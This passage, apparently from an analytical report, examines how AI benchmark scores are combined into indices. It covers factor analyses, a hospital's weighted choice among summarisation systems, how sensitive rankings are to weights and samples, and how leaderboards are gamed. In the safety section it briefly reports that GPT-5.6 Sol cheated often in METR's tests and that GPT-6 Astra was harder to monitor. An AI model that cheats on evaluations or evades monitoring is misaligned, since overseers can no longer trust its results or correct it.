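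Some evidence of hidden specialisation may also be a product of the method. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, removed the first component from the results of 19 models on five tests. The leftover correlations averaged −0.24, which Krakauer takes as a sign that the general factor hides groups of specialised skills. But the first component weighted the five tests almost equally, so removing it is much like subtracting each model's average. Each model's five leftover scores then add up to about zero, and if the leftover scores vary by a similar amount on each test, the correlations between tests must average about −0.25. The correlations for individual pairs of tests are more informative. Competition mathematics and graduate science still had a correlation of 0.59, which suggests that they share something beyond general ability.

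### One factor, but better predictions with three

Zhu asked whether benchmarks meant to resemble paid work measure anything that a general score misses. The data came from the Artificial Analysis leaderboard, which on 6 July 2026 listed 548 configurations, each a model at one reasoning setting. Zhu kept 421 of them and twelve benchmarks, but the main analyses use only the 96 configurations with results on all twelve.

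Four of the benchmarks count as economic. GDPval covers professional tasks, Terminal-Bench v2.1 covers command-line jobs, τ³-Banking covers multi-step banking procedures, and τ²-Bench covers tasks that require software tools. The other eight test a range of abilities, including science, factual knowledge, handling long documents and following instructions.

Parallel analysis kept only one component, which accounted for 79.4% of the total variance. The second component had a variance of 0.91 out of 12, well below the 1.57 that random data of the same size can produce. Zhu also extracted three factors to look for finer structure, and the first accounted for 74.5% of the common variance. (With only one factor, that share would be 100% by definition.) Release date explained about half of the variation in the first factor (R² = 0.505).

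Zhu then subtracted from each result the part that release date could predict. The first factor's share fell by 14.9 percentage points to 59.6%, just short of the 15-point drop that the analysis plan had specified. The 95% interval ran from a rise of 5.3 points to a fall of 32.7, so the true drop could be large, small or zero. Parallel analysis still kept one dimension, so the economic benchmarks did not form a factor of their own.

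When Zhu extracted three factors anyway, all four economic benchmarks loaded mainly on the same one, along with a test of factual recall and a harder set of command-line tasks. Zhu's paper classes neither of these last two as economic, although the original analysis plan had counted the command-line tasks as economic. The factor seems to reflect agentic work more than paid work, and it resembles the positive side of Epoch's second component.

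In the second part of the study, Zhu hid one economic benchmark at a time and predicted its results from several summaries of the other eleven. To keep the test fair, Zhu estimated the factors without data from the models whose scores were being predicted.

| Information used | Share of variation explained (%) |
|---|---|
| Release date and model size | 45.9 |
| First factor alone | 11.0 |
| Average of the other benchmarks | 77.1 |
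| Three factors | 80.8 |
| Three factors and details of the model | 80.0 |

The plain average did very well, and the three factors did slightly better. With each benchmark scaled to a variance of 1, the three factors reduced the squared error by 0.037 (95% interval 0.019 to 0.055). If results on a benchmark have a standard deviation of ten percentage points, the typical error falls from about 4.7 points to 4.3. The improvement was clear for three of the four economic benchmarks, but the interval for τ²-Bench included zero.

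The average reduction was even larger for the other eight benchmarks, at 0.048. A single average therefore loses some information about nearly every test, not just about paid work.

Zhu got these results with ridge regression, which adds up weighted inputs and discourages large weights. Another linear method gave almost the same gain. But two methods based on decision trees, which sort models into groups by whether an input is above or below a threshold, did worse with three factors than with the average. Their squared error rose by 0.23 and 0.18, several times the gain from ridge regression.

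The reversal is weaker evidence for a single dimension than those numbers suggest. The tree methods were less accurate than ridge regression even when they used the average. A likely reason they got worse is that general ability is spread over the three factors. Ridge regression can put it back together with a simple sum, but a decision tree has to approximate the sum with many small steps, and 96 configurations are too few to do that well. Still, the analysis plan did not say which method to use, so a reader can't treat the favourable result as a prediction that Zhu committed to in advance. (By Zhu's own file records, the plan was ready 59 minutes before the data were captured, but its public deposit came later.)

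Finding only one factor is consistent with predicting better from three. Parallel analysis tests whether the second dimension is larger than chance could make it. With 96 configurations and twelve tests, the second dimension would need about 13% of the total variance to pass, and it had less than 8%. The prediction test has no minimum size, so a small dimension counts if it reliably reduces the error. In the four-test example above, the second component accounted for only 12.5% of the variance, yet weighting the tests differently raised the share explained from 70% to 82%.

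But better predictions don't show that the economic benchmarks add information the academic ones lack. When Zhu hid one economic benchmark, the other three were still used as predictors, and results on Terminal-Bench v2.1 could be predicted partly from the harder set of command-line tasks. Zhu acknowledges that hiding all four at once would have been a stricter test.

### Models released together

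Most of these studies compare models from different years, which makes test results look more alike than they will to a buyer choosing among current models. Almost every test ranks a model from 2025 above one from 2019. Epoch AI points out that METR's time horizons cover models from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025, and that this wide range leads to high correlations with other tests. A test that covers only models from the past year may disagree with others much more.

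The arithmetic is simple. If each result is again general ability plus an unrelated strength specific to the test, the correlation between two tests is

r = G / (G + S),

where G is the variance of general ability among the models and S is the variance of each specific strength. If G is 3 and S is 1, the correlation is 0.75. Now keep only models from the same few months, and suppose that G falls to 0.5 while S stays at 1. The correlation drops to 0.33, although neither the tests nor the models have changed. If the results follow a bell curve, the two tests agree on the better of two models 77% of the time in the first case and 61% in the second.

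Krakauer's data show a drop of this kind. The average correlation between four tests was 0.90 among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, but 0.43 among four models from September 2024 onwards. Krakauer suggests that models became more specialised once developers began training them to reason at length, but warns that four models are too few to confirm this. Some of the tests were also nearly saturated by then, so more of the remaining differences in scores may have been due to chance.

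Differences in general ability remain after accounting for release date. When Krakauer removed the trend over time from the results of the 19 models, the first component still explained 77% of the variance, down from 90%. Models released in the same month can differ greatly in size and price. A buyer choosing between a developer's flagship and its cheapest model can expect the flagship to score higher on most tests, and an index will show that.

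Choosing between two flagships is harder. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra came out within days of each other and had the same index score, so they differed almost entirely in specific strengths. Zhu's data suggest that many buyers will be in a similar position. Zhu sorted 409 configurations into groups and found two tiers, with average index scores of 13.7 and 37.1. The gap between these tiers accounts for much of the variation that the general factor explains, but a buyer who wants a leading model will look only at the upper tier.

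The ADeLe Team, which promotes a rival method of evaluation, criticizes factor analysis more broadly because it can find only abilities on which the models in the sample differ. If every model can write grammatical English, or none can learn from last week's mistakes, that ability adds nothing to the correlations and can't appear as a factor. So finding one factor doesn't mean that models have only one ability.

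The team's own argument shows how models can have one to three underlying abilities and still be "jagged", meaning strong in some areas and strangely weak in others, although the team also claims that these two descriptions are inconsistent. If all models are good at science questions and bad at visual puzzles, each has a jagged profile, but the differences between them may still lie along one dimension. A buyer deciding whether to use AI at all can't ignore a weakness that all models share, even though it doesn't help in choosing between them.

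The team instead defines 18 abilities in advance, rates how much of each a task requires, and estimates how demanding a task each model can handle. The method was then used to predict each model's chance of success on kinds of tasks it had not seen. When one task the model solved was compared with one it failed, the method gave the solved task the higher chance between 73% and 85% of the time, depending on the model. Guessing would give 50%. The team doesn't report how well a single ability would have predicted results on the same tasks, so these figures don't show how much the extra abilities help.

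### Why the tests go together

Epoch AI offers two explanations for the general dimension. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so improving it makes a model better at everything. In the "contingent" world, models have many unrelated abilities that developers have to improve separately. Scores still rise together because customers want models that can do many things, so developers pay for all of these improvements at once.

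Benchmark results look much the same whether one general ability or many separate skills produce them. Krakauer mentions that in 1916 the psychologist Godfrey Thomson objected to the idea of general intelligence in people. Thomson argued that tests can correlate because they draw on overlapping skills, with no single ability behind them. Suppose there are a thousand small, unrelated skills, and each test uses a random 70% of them equally. Any two tests will then have a correlation of about 0.7, close to Epoch's median of 0.73.

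The difference matters to a buyer whose task isn't on any benchmark. In the deep world, a high index score is a good reason to expect a model to do the task well, but in the contingent world that is true only if developers have worked on that kind of task. The hospital's discharge summaries may or may not be that kind of task. They require reading, writing and medical knowledge, all of which developers test heavily, but few developers may have trained a model to notice the one detail in a patient's notes that signals danger.

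Claudiness is some evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on agentic coding and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a result. Epoch considers this evidence weak and gives more weight to developers' heavy spending on specialised training data, which they would have less reason to buy if improvements carried over easily from one skill to another. That spending isn't conclusive either, since specialised training may also improve other skills.

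A better check would be whether results on an unusual test, one that no developer has trained for, still follow the general dimension. But outsiders don't know what is in the training data, so they can't be sure a test is unusual. Epoch also suspects that tests on which the best models do badly get more attention, which would make exceptions to the general pattern seem more common than they are.

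### Whether safety follows capability

In 2024, Ren and colleagues reported in *Safetywashing* that scores on many safety benchmarks rise with general capability. A developer could therefore present an ordinary improvement in capability as progress on safety. A buyer who already has a capability index would also learn little from such a safety score.

The later factor analyses can't show whether this is still true, because they mostly leave safety out. Kearns notes that none of the 19 reasoning tasks assesses safety, and Zhu's twelve benchmarks include no test of refusals or deception. The closest is a factual recall test that deducts points for invented answers, which loaded at 0.69 on the agentic factor after adjustment for release date. But a model can improve its score either by knowing more or by admitting ignorance more often, and only the second is a change in honesty.

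Safety measures differ in how much they depend on general capability. Misuse often requires knowledge, and in the four-ability version of the index, questions about knowledge relevant to chemical and biological weapons fall on the same axis as graduate science questions. A higher general score is therefore a warning sign, at least before any safeguards. How often a model refuses requests depends more on its training, because a developer can make the same model stricter or more lenient.

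A model's tendency to deceive people or break rules may not consistently rise or fall with its capability. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra handled unsafe requests better than GPT-5.6 Sol but was harder to monitor, so one safety measure improved while another got worse. Sol's frequent cheating in METR's tests also shows that a capable model can still behave badly. These comparisons cover too few models to estimate a correlation.

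Even a strong correlation wouldn't let an index replace a safety test. Suppose the percentage of high-risk cases that a system flags has a correlation of 0.8 with a general index, and a standard deviation of ten percentage points across systems. The index then explains 64% of the variation, which leaves a typical error of six points. A system predicted to flag 88% of high-risk cases would still have about a 30% chance of flagging fewer than 85%. A hospital that requires at least 85% would have to test flagging directly.

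## Testing whether the ranking survives other weights, tests and samples

At the hospital's prices, B scores 428 and C scores 425. Before signing a contract based on this three-point lead, the hospital should test how easily it disappears by changing the weights, leaving out one measure at a time, and allowing for chance errors in the test results. Each time, it should record which system comes first and how much it would lose by buying B anyway. A reversal that happens one time in twenty and costs thousands of dollars deserves more attention than frequent reversals that never cost more than a dollar.

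### Break-even weights

B scores 17 points higher than C on danger-flagging, but C scores seven points higher on accuracy and costs $10 less. With accuracy at $3 a point, C's advantages are worth $31, so B is the better choice only if a point of danger-flagging is worth more than $31/17, or about $1.82. The hospital's figure was $2, which leaves a margin of 18 cents. If a point is worth $1.50 instead, B's lead is worth $25.50, and choosing B leaves the hospital $5.50 worse off per 1,000 summaries.

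It is often easier to judge whether a weight is above or below its break-even value than to set the weight exactly. By the earlier conversion, the break-even weight of $1.82 a point equals about $3.65 for each missed danger prevented. If the hospital is sure that preventing one is worth more than that, and $3 for accuracy is right, it should prefer B to C, whether the exact value is $4 or $40.

The rate for accuracy may be wrong too. B beats C when 17d is greater than 7a + 10, where a is the dollar value of a point of accuracy and d is the dollar value of a point of danger-flagging. If each rate could be up to 50% too high or too low, with all values in that range equally likely, B comes first 59% of the time and C 41%. A never comes first, because that would require accuracy to be worth more than about $12.60 a point and danger-flagging more than about $5.80.

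Buying B would be a mistake in two cases out of five, but it is still the better choice on average. If cases where the hospital buys the better system count as zero, the average loss per 1,000 summaries is $3.42 from buying B and $6.42 from buying C. The $3 difference is B's original lead, because in a weighted sum the average lead over uncertain weights equals the lead at the average weights. The hospital should also pay no more than $3.42 per 1,000 summaries to find out its exact rates.

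Leaving out one measure at a time gives these scores:

| System | All three measures | Without accuracy | Without danger-flagging | Without cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 416 | 140 | 236 | 456 |
| B | 428 | 164 | 234 | 458 |
| C | 425 | 140 | 265 | 445 |

B stays first if accuracy or cost is left out, but drops to last if danger-flagging is left out. The case for B therefore depends on its danger-flagging result, which the hospital should check most carefully. The drop is no reason to buy C, because the hospital intends to count danger-flagging.

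### Chance errors in the test results

Suppose the hospital tested each system on its own random sample of 500 summaries for accuracy and another of 200 high-risk cases for danger-flagging. A proportion p measured on n cases has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). The squared standard error of the difference between two systems is the sum of their squared standard errors.

| Measure | B's lead over C | Standard error | Standard error in dollars |
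|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | −7 points | 1.75 points | $5.25 |
| Danger-flagging | 17 points | 3.07 points | $6.15 |

Cost has no sampling error, so the standard error of the total difference is √(5.25² + 6.15²), or about $8. The 95% interval for B's $3 lead over C runs from −$13 to $19. The score therefore doesn't show which system ranks higher, although the two clearly differ on each measure.

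The same tests are good enough to reject D. B leads D by $63 on the total, which is more than seven standard errors. The hospital can be more confident in this lead than in B's dominance over D, because B's two-point lead on danger-flagging is only about one standard error. In a new sample, D could easily flag more dangers than B, but it would still be far behind on the total.

To make a $3 lead equal to two standard errors, the hospital would need about 29 times as many cases, or 14,500 summaries and 5,800 high-risk cases for each system. Testing both systems on the same cases reduces the standard error, because some cases are hard for every system and that difficulty cancels out in the comparison. But the reduction would be only from $8 to about $6.30, even if the two systems' mistakes overlapped as much as possible.

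More testing may not be worth the cost. If the hospital knows nothing about B and C except these results, there is a 36% chance that C is really better. The average loss from buying B, counting the cases where B is better as zero, is about $2 per 1,000 summaries. A hospital that produces 100,000 summaries a year would lose about $200 a year on average, much less than it would cost to have doctors check thousands more summaries. It can reasonably buy B without knowing which system is better.

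Readers of published benchmarks often can't do this calculation. In 2025, Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 papers on language model benchmarks and found that only 16% reported uncertainty estimates or statistical tests. A reader can work out a rough standard error from the number of questions, but not how much the result would change if the tester ran the same model again or worded the questions differently.

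*Benchmark²* (Qian, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much model rankings depend on the sample of questions. The researchers built shortened versions of 15 benchmarks, drew repeated samples of questions, and compared the resulting rankings by Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The average tau was 0.76 for mathematics, 0.73 for reasoning and 0.58 for knowledge and understanding, so between 12% and 21% of pairs changed order from one sample to another. Full-length tests would be steadier. Each full benchmark had an average tau of between 0.52 and 0.79 with the others in its field, so drawing new questions for a short test can disturb a ranking about as much as switching to a different test.

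### A nearly one-dimensional leaderboard with an open top place

*BenchScope* (Sha and Zhao, 2026) shows that the choice of weights can decide which model comes first even when test results mostly reflect one general factor.

Their measure of how many separate things a set of tests captures is called effective dimensionality. They start from the components that a principal component analysis finds. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the components' shares of the total variance, then

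effective dimensionality = 1 / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …).

The result is 1 if one component accounts for everything, and k if k components have equal shares. In the earlier example with two coding tests and two maths tests, the shares were 82.5%, 12.5%, 2.5% and 2.5%, which gives 1.43, so the four tests behave like fewer than one and a half independent tests.

Sha and Zhao calculated the effective dimensionality of the second version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a now-retired ranking of openly available models. The leaderboard averaged scores on six tests, covering instruction-following, mathematics, science, knowledge and two kinds of reasoning. For 4,576 models, the effective dimensionality was 1.7 out of a possible 6, and it ranged from 1.49 to 2.20 across seven subgroups of models. BBH, a set of reasoning tasks, and MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge, ranked the models almost identically, with a rank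 correlation of 0.96.

The model that led under equal weights lost first place in 38% of 10,000 random sets of weights, drawn so that every combination adding up to 100% was equally likely. Across those draws, 23 models came first at least once. The leader changed in 12% of draws when the weights were kept close to equal, and in 63% when one or two tests were allowed to dominate. The leader under equal weights ranked 441st in mathematics, so a buyer who wanted a mathematics tutor could have found hundreds of better models.

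Dropping a near-duplicate test, MMLU-Pro, also changed the leader. The effective dimensionality moved by less than 0.02, and 97% of pairs of models stayed in the same order, but the former leader fell to fourth place and 1,477 models moved by more than 100 places. Sha and Zhao advise that when two tests have a correlation above 0.9, maintainers can retire one without losing information. By their own results, this is wrong for a reader who wants to know which model is best. The ranking changes partly because dropping a test changes the weights of the others. BBH and MMLU-Pro together made up a third of the average, but without MMLU-Pro, BBH makes up only a fifth. A maintainer who wants to stop running MMLU-Pro could double the weight of BBH to keep the balance roughly as it was.

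A small example shows how a ranking can be nearly one-dimensional and still have no clear winner:

| Model | Test 1 | Test 2 |
|---|---|---|
| V | 20 | 22 |
| W | 40 | 38 |
| X | 60 | 61 |
| Y | 80 | 77 |
| Z | 78 | 80 |

The correlation between the tests is 0.996, and the effective dimensionality is 1.004. Yet Y wins if Test 1 has more than 60% of the weight, and Z wins otherwise. V, W and X raise the correlation, but a buyer who wants the best model is choosing between Y and Z. The worse choice scores at most three points lower. BenchScope's 38% shows how often the leader changes, but not how much a buyer would lose by keeping the old leader.

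The strongest models on the leaderboard also differed from one another in more ways than those just below them did. Sha and Zhao sorted the models by total score and calculated the effective dimensionality for 500 neighbouring models at a time. It fell from 2.65 among the weakest to 1.40 in the upper middle, then rose to 2.52 among the strongest. They suggest that the developers of the strongest models prioritised different abilities in training, such as reasoning, knowledge or following instructions. The choice of weights therefore matters more among the strongest models, which a buyer is most likely to consider, than among those just below them.

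Effective dimensionality is a quick check for redundant tests, but it does not measure the number of abilities. It is 29 for BigCodeBench, a programming benchmark with 1,140 tasks. Yet only about eight components were larger than chance could explain, and only two or three reappeared reliably across split halves of the models. Effective dimensionality also depends on which models are in the sample, and it fell from 29 to 7 with ten models instead of 153.

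The separate results are also subject to chance error. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems, Sha and Zhao point out that the second-ranked agent solved 54.5% of the problems from one software library, while the third-ranked agent solved 77.3%. Those percentages are consistent with 12 and 17 problems out of 22. If those are the counts, the gap is only about 1.6 standard errors, which is too small to justify a buyer reversing the overall ranking.

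### How closely one score can follow two tests

Sha and Zhao also prove a limit on how well any index can represent two tests at once. Suppose the two tests have a correlation of ρ, and we scale each to have a variance of 1. Their sum then has a variance of 2 + 2ρ and a covariance of 1 + ρ with each test. Its correlation with either test is therefore

(1 + ρ) / √(2 + 2ρ) = √((1 + ρ)/2).

Moving weight towards one test raises the index's correlation with that test and lowers its correlation with the other. Equal weights therefore make the lower of the two correlations as high as possible.

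We can see this limit by drawing the two tests as arrows of length 1, separated by an angle whose cosine is ρ. An index is a third arrow, and it is closest to both tests when it points halfway between them. Its correlation with each test is then the cosine of half the angle, which is the same formula. Adding other tests to the index can't raise this limit, because no arrow can be less than half the angle from both.

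| Correlation between the two tests | Highest correlation an index can have with both |
|---|---|
| 0.96 | 0.99 |
| 0.50 | 0.87 |
| −0.64 | 0.42 |

The last row comes from MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, and MuSR, which tests reasoning about long stories. An index that correlates at 0.42 with each test explains only about 18% of the variation in each, so it would be a poor guide to either skill.

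But the negative correlation holds only in a subset of 188 models with detailed published results, which over-represents well-known models. Across all 4,576 models, the correlation between the two tests is about 0.5, and the ceiling is 0.87. The correlation is positive partly because larger models tend to do better on both tests. Adjusting for size still leaves a correlation of about 0.32 in the wider group, while the correlation in the subset stays at about −0.63. The calculation for the subset is also approximate, because the researchers put rank correlations into a formula meant for ordinary correlations.

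A buyer whose shortlist is long enough should therefore calculate the correlation for the models on it. The hospital has only three systems to compare, so looking at the table is simpler.

### When different weights give the same answer

Psychologists have known since the 1970s that precise weights often add little. In 1976, Howard Wainer argued that when several measures predict an outcome, equal weights usually predict it almost as accurately as the best-fitting weights, provided that each measure is scored so that higher values predict a higher outcome. Equal weights can do better on new data, because weights estimated from a small sample partly fit the chance errors in that sample. In 1979, Robyn Dawes described cases, such as predicting students' grades, in which equally weighted sums predicted better than expert judges.

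Suppose an index has six tests, and every two tests have a correlation of 0.7. One version weights them equally, and another gives half of the weight to one test and a tenth to each of the others. If each test is scaled to have a variance of 1, the equally weighted version has a variance of 0.75, and the other has a variance of 0.79. Their covariance is also 0.75, so the correlation between them is √(0.75/0.79), or about 0.97, even though one test's weight has tripled. If the scores follow a bell curve, the two versions put about 93% of pairs of models in the same order. Most of the pairs they order differently will have close scores, so choosing the wrong model will usually make little difference.

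Wainer and Dawes were predicting outcomes, so they could later check their predictions against what happened. The hospital's weights reflect its priorities, so no later result can show that equal weights would have been just as good. The argument for equal weights also holds only if the measures mostly rise together, and the hospital's measures don't.

The leading places in *StoreBench* hardly depend on the weights. Raghuvanshi, Vedere and Wang (2026) had seven language models run a simulated online clothes shop for 30 to 45 days, in 11 scenarios such as a supplier failure or a sudden fall in demand. The score gives 70% to business results, 20% to reliability (shipping on time and handling returns) and 10% to staying on the job. The researchers also ranked the models with weights of 50%, 40% and 10%, and again on business results alone. The top four models and the bottom one kept their places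 each time.

Three sets of weights would normally be a weak test, but here a look at the components settles the matter:

| Model | Business | Reliability | Score with the published weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.614 | 0.852 | 0.700 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.573 | 0.834 | 0.668 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.520 | 0.822 | 0.629 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 0.465 | 0.805 | 0.587 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.440 | 0.719 | 0.552 |
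| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.398 | 0.799 | 0.538 |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 0.226 | 0.644 | 0.387 |

All seven models got full marks for staying on the job, so their order depends only on business and reliability. Each of the top four beats every model below it on both, so no set of positive weights could change its place. Only Gemini and GPT-5.6 Sol can swap. Gemini leads by 0.042 on business and trails by 0.080 on reliability, so GPT-5.6 Sol moves ahead once reliability has more than about 53% of the weight of business. Reliability has 29% of the weight of business in the published weights and 80% in the second set, so Gemini is ahead under the first and GPT-5.6 Sol under the second.

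The weights on the scenarios matter more. Each scenario counts equally in the average. DeepSeek's model leads in four of them, Claude Opus 4.8 in four, Claude Fable 5 in two and Qwen3.8-Max in one. Opus leads when a big supplier fails, when demand silently crashes, during a trade war and when several crises come at once. If those four scenarios had more than about 58% of the weight, instead of 36%, Opus would come first overall. Grouping scenarios after seeing the results, as this paragraph does, can make several models look best, so a shop owner should decide which crises to plan for before reading the table.

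Changing the test also changed the order. In a separate trial, the models ran the shop for a full simulated year with different supporting software. Qwen3.8-Max rose from fourth to second, and the top four finished within 0.01 of each other. Raghuvanshi and colleagues can't tell how much of the change came from the longer period and how much from the software.

The comparison with people depends on which attempts count. Human experts averaged 0.708, ahead of DeepSeek's model at 0.700. But the researchers had replaced three of the 33 human results with later attempts, two of them by people who had received coaching after a first try. Using the earliest completed attempts lowers the human average to 0.656, behind both DeepSeek's model and Claude Opus 4.8, without any change to the weights.

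### Changing the scoring model

Analysts can also replace the average with a different kind of score, as Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) did in *AI Cartography* for more than 4,000 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard. They assumed that each answer depends on a model's general ability and on a further ability specific to the test it comes from. They estimated general ability from the answers and from the model's size, how it was trained and who submitted it. They then compared the ranking by general ability with the original ranking.

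The two rankings had a correlation of 0.86 and put about 83% of pairs of models in the same order. About 90% of the models in the top tenth stayed there. But only one of the roughly 40 models in the top 1% stayed in that group, compared with 64% of those in the bottom 1%.

If both scores followed a bell curve with the same overall correlation, about half of the models in the top 1% would have stayed there. Far fewer did, so something must set the top entries apart. Hardy and colleagues attribute this to noise in how the leaderboard worked, including differences between contributors. They may be right, since contributors could tune their models for the six tests. But Hardy and colleagues' ranking also leaves out each model's strength on particular tests, which a buyer may want to know, and it partly reflects what the researchers would expect of a model with that size and training. The ranking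 shows that first place depends on the scoring model, but it doesn't establish that the new leaders are better.

The *Global Index on Responsible AI* (Adeleke, Adams and colleagues, 2026) scores 135 countries on how well they govern AI. A statistical check ranked the countries in 47 ways. Of these, 42 combined one of seven normalisation methods, one of three sets of weights and one of two kinds of average, and the other five used ranks or pairwise comparisons. The ranks were steadiest at the top and the bottom, but even with only the linear methods, about a third of the countries moved by more than ten places.

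Leaving out a single indicator made little difference. Removing the most influential one, the share of electricity from low-carbon sources, moved countries by 34 places in total, or a quarter of a place each on average. Switching from the ordinary average to a geometric one changed the ranks most, especially with equal weights, because many countries have zeros or very uneven scores. Equal weights are a large change from the published ones, which are 60% for government policy, 30% for general conditions such as the rule of law and 10% for the involvement of civil society.

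Adeleke and colleagues publish a range of ranks beside each country's official one, which few AI leaderboards do. Norway is first throughout its range. China is 42nd, with a range from 40th to 72nd, and South Africa is 77th, with a range from 48th to 79th. The ranges show that Norway's place is secure and that South Africa's could be much better under other reasonable choices. But they cover only 15 linear variants that use ordinary averages, and they exclude each country's highest and lowest rank. The researchers chose these variants because they are closest to the index's own method, so the ranges leave out the geometric averages that moved countries most.

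## Deciding whether to publish the score, the profile or both

If an evaluator publishes only the separate results, readers have to combine them themselves, and most will do it in their heads. A doctor reading the hospital's table might prefer B to A because B misses fewer dangers, C to B because C is cheaper, and A to C because A misses fewer dangers. Each choice sounds sensible, but together they form a circle, so the purchase depends on the order in which the doctor compares the systems. A formula that uses the same weights in every comparison can't produce such a circle.

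### Formulas against expert judgement

Psychologists have studied how well people combine information in this way when they select employees and students. In 2013, Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, in *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions*, pooled 17 studies in which experts and a formula made predictions about people's success. Both worked from test scores, interviews and similar evidence, and the experts often had more of it than the formula. The researchers then compared the correlations between the predictions and what happened later:

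| Outcome | Formula | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Job performance | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| Advancement at work | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| Results in job training | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| Grades | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| Other academic results | 0.47 | 0.46 |

Some of the formulas had weights fitted to the outcome, which overstates their accuracy because the weights partly fit chance. With the strictest correction for this, the formulas' advantage disappeared for two of the five outcomes, though the experts didn't do better for any of the five. But fitting can't be the whole explanation, because in eight of the 25 comparisons the formula gave every score the same weight, and it beat the experts in all eight. The experts won only one comparison, which had a sample of 38 students.

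Kuncel and colleagues attribute the gap to experts focusing too much on whatever stands out and applying their weights inconsistently. An expert may give past achievements a lot of weight for one candidate and very little for the next, and these adjustments seldom improve the prediction. Earlier research found that an equation fitted to an expert's own past judgements usually predicts better than the expert does. Experts are still good at gathering information, and where there is too little data to fit weights, Kuncel and colleagues suggest having several experts set them and using a formula to add up the weighted measures.

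The hospital could work the same way, but these studies, like Wainer's and Dawes's, tested predictions against a known outcome, so they can't show whether a point of danger-flagging is worth $2. If a doctor prefers C although the formula puts B first, the doctor may be inconsistent, or the formula may leave out something the hospital cares about. To find out which, the hospital can ask the doctor for a reason and apply it to every system. If the doctor says C's summaries are easier to read, the hospital can add readability to the measures and score A and B on it too.

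A publisher who releases a profile without a total can provide the results in a spreadsheet where readers enter their own weights, so that they don't have to rely on intuition. But many readers won't do this, and those who do may try different weights until their favourite system ranks first.

### What a published score does to developers

Developers respond to rankings, so what the evaluator publishes can change the systems themselves, which the discussion so far has assumed stay the same. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed this kind of problem in 1991, for workers who divide their effort among several tasks when the employer can measure only some of them. Rewarding a measured task makes people work harder on it but draws effort away from the others. In one of their examples, teachers whose pay depends on pupils' test scores may spend less time on curiosity and creative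 thinking, which the tests don't measure.

Suppose a company that makes a system for writing discharge summaries can improve its accuracy or its wording. For every 1,000 summaries, a month of work on accuracy adds half a point, worth $1.50 to the hospital, and a month on wording saves doctors reading time worth $2. With no ranking, the company spends six months on each, and the hospital gains $21. If somebody then publishes a ranking based only on accuracy, the company might do 13 months of work instead of 12 and spend it all on accuracy. Accuracy would rise by 6.5 points instead of three, but the hospital would gain only $19.50, which is $1.50 less than before despite the extra month of work.

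If a month of work raises measure i by gᵢ points and the score gives that measure a weight of wᵢ, the month adds wᵢgᵢ to the score. A developer who cares only about the score will work on the measure with the largest wᵢgᵢ. A buyer who values a point on measure i at vᵢ would want the developer to work on the one with the largest vᵢgᵢ. Both would choose the same measure if the score includes everything the buyer values and its weights match the buyer's trade-off rates.

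A score can rank today's systems correctly and still give developers bad incentives. If all the systems write equally clearly, leaving out clarity doesn't change their order. But once developers compete on the score, clarity may get worse. This is a reason to be careful about dropping a test just because every model gets nearly full marks on it. The evaluator can take the test out of the average but still require a minimum score on it, so that a developer can't let the skill decline unnoticed.

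Holmström and Milgrom showed that when an important task can't be measured, it can be best to reward the measured tasks only weakly, or to pay a flat wage. Buyers could apply this by using a published score to draw up a shortlist, then running their own trial to choose from it. A company would then gain little from raising its score by another half-point.

### Evidence of gaming in AI rankings

The cheapest way to raise a score may not improve the product at all. Chatbot Arena, an influential ranking of language models, asks members of the public to type a request and vote for the better of two anonymous answers. A statistical model turns the votes into scores. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, combined records of two million of these contests and found that some companies could test many versions of a model in private and publish only one. They counted 27 private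 versions from Meta in the weeks before it released Llama 4. (Some of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes in the ranking.)

Choosing the best of several results inflates a score even when the versions are identical. The researchers entered two copies of the same model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so chance could easily produce the 17-point gap, but a company could still benefit by keeping the higher score. If the margins are 95% intervals, the best of ten identical copies would on average score about 16 points too high. Two different versions of a larger model were further apart, at 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

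The size of the advantage is disputed. Singh and colleagues simulated it, but their paper gives a gain of about 100 points from ten versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. LMArena, which runs the ranking, replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the numbers in the original plot had nothing to do with Chatbot Arena. A separate note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, reports negligible differences in a simulation of 50 identical entries and argues that the original result depended entirely on how much the simulated scores were assumed to vary.

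These results partly answer different questions. The lucky part of a score shrinks as votes accumulate if a company's versions are identical, but if they differ, the company keeps the one voters like best, and more votes won't remove that advantage. The organisers also pointed out that they publish a score only for the model a company releases. The programmer Willison replied that a company can still pick the winner from dozens of versions and withdraw the others. Singh and colleagues want the organisers to limit each company to a few private versions at a time, such as three, and to publish every score.

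Developers can also train for the ranking. Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small model for the same number of steps, with 0%, 30% or 70% of the training data taken from Arena contests. Another language model then judged their answers to a set of Arena requests against those of a fixed opponent, and the copies won 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9% of the time, respectively. On the multiple-choice test MMLU, they scored 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%. The Arena data more than doubled the win rate without improving general knowledge, so a reader who saw only the win rate would have thought the third copy much better all round.

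Fixed tests can also be contaminated, meaning that their questions or answers were in a model's training data. This can happen by accident because developers collect training text from the internet. In February 2026, OpenAI said that the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified was no longer a useful measure of coding ability. It found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems, and that many of the problems it checked had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions.

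### How many tests a developer has to rig

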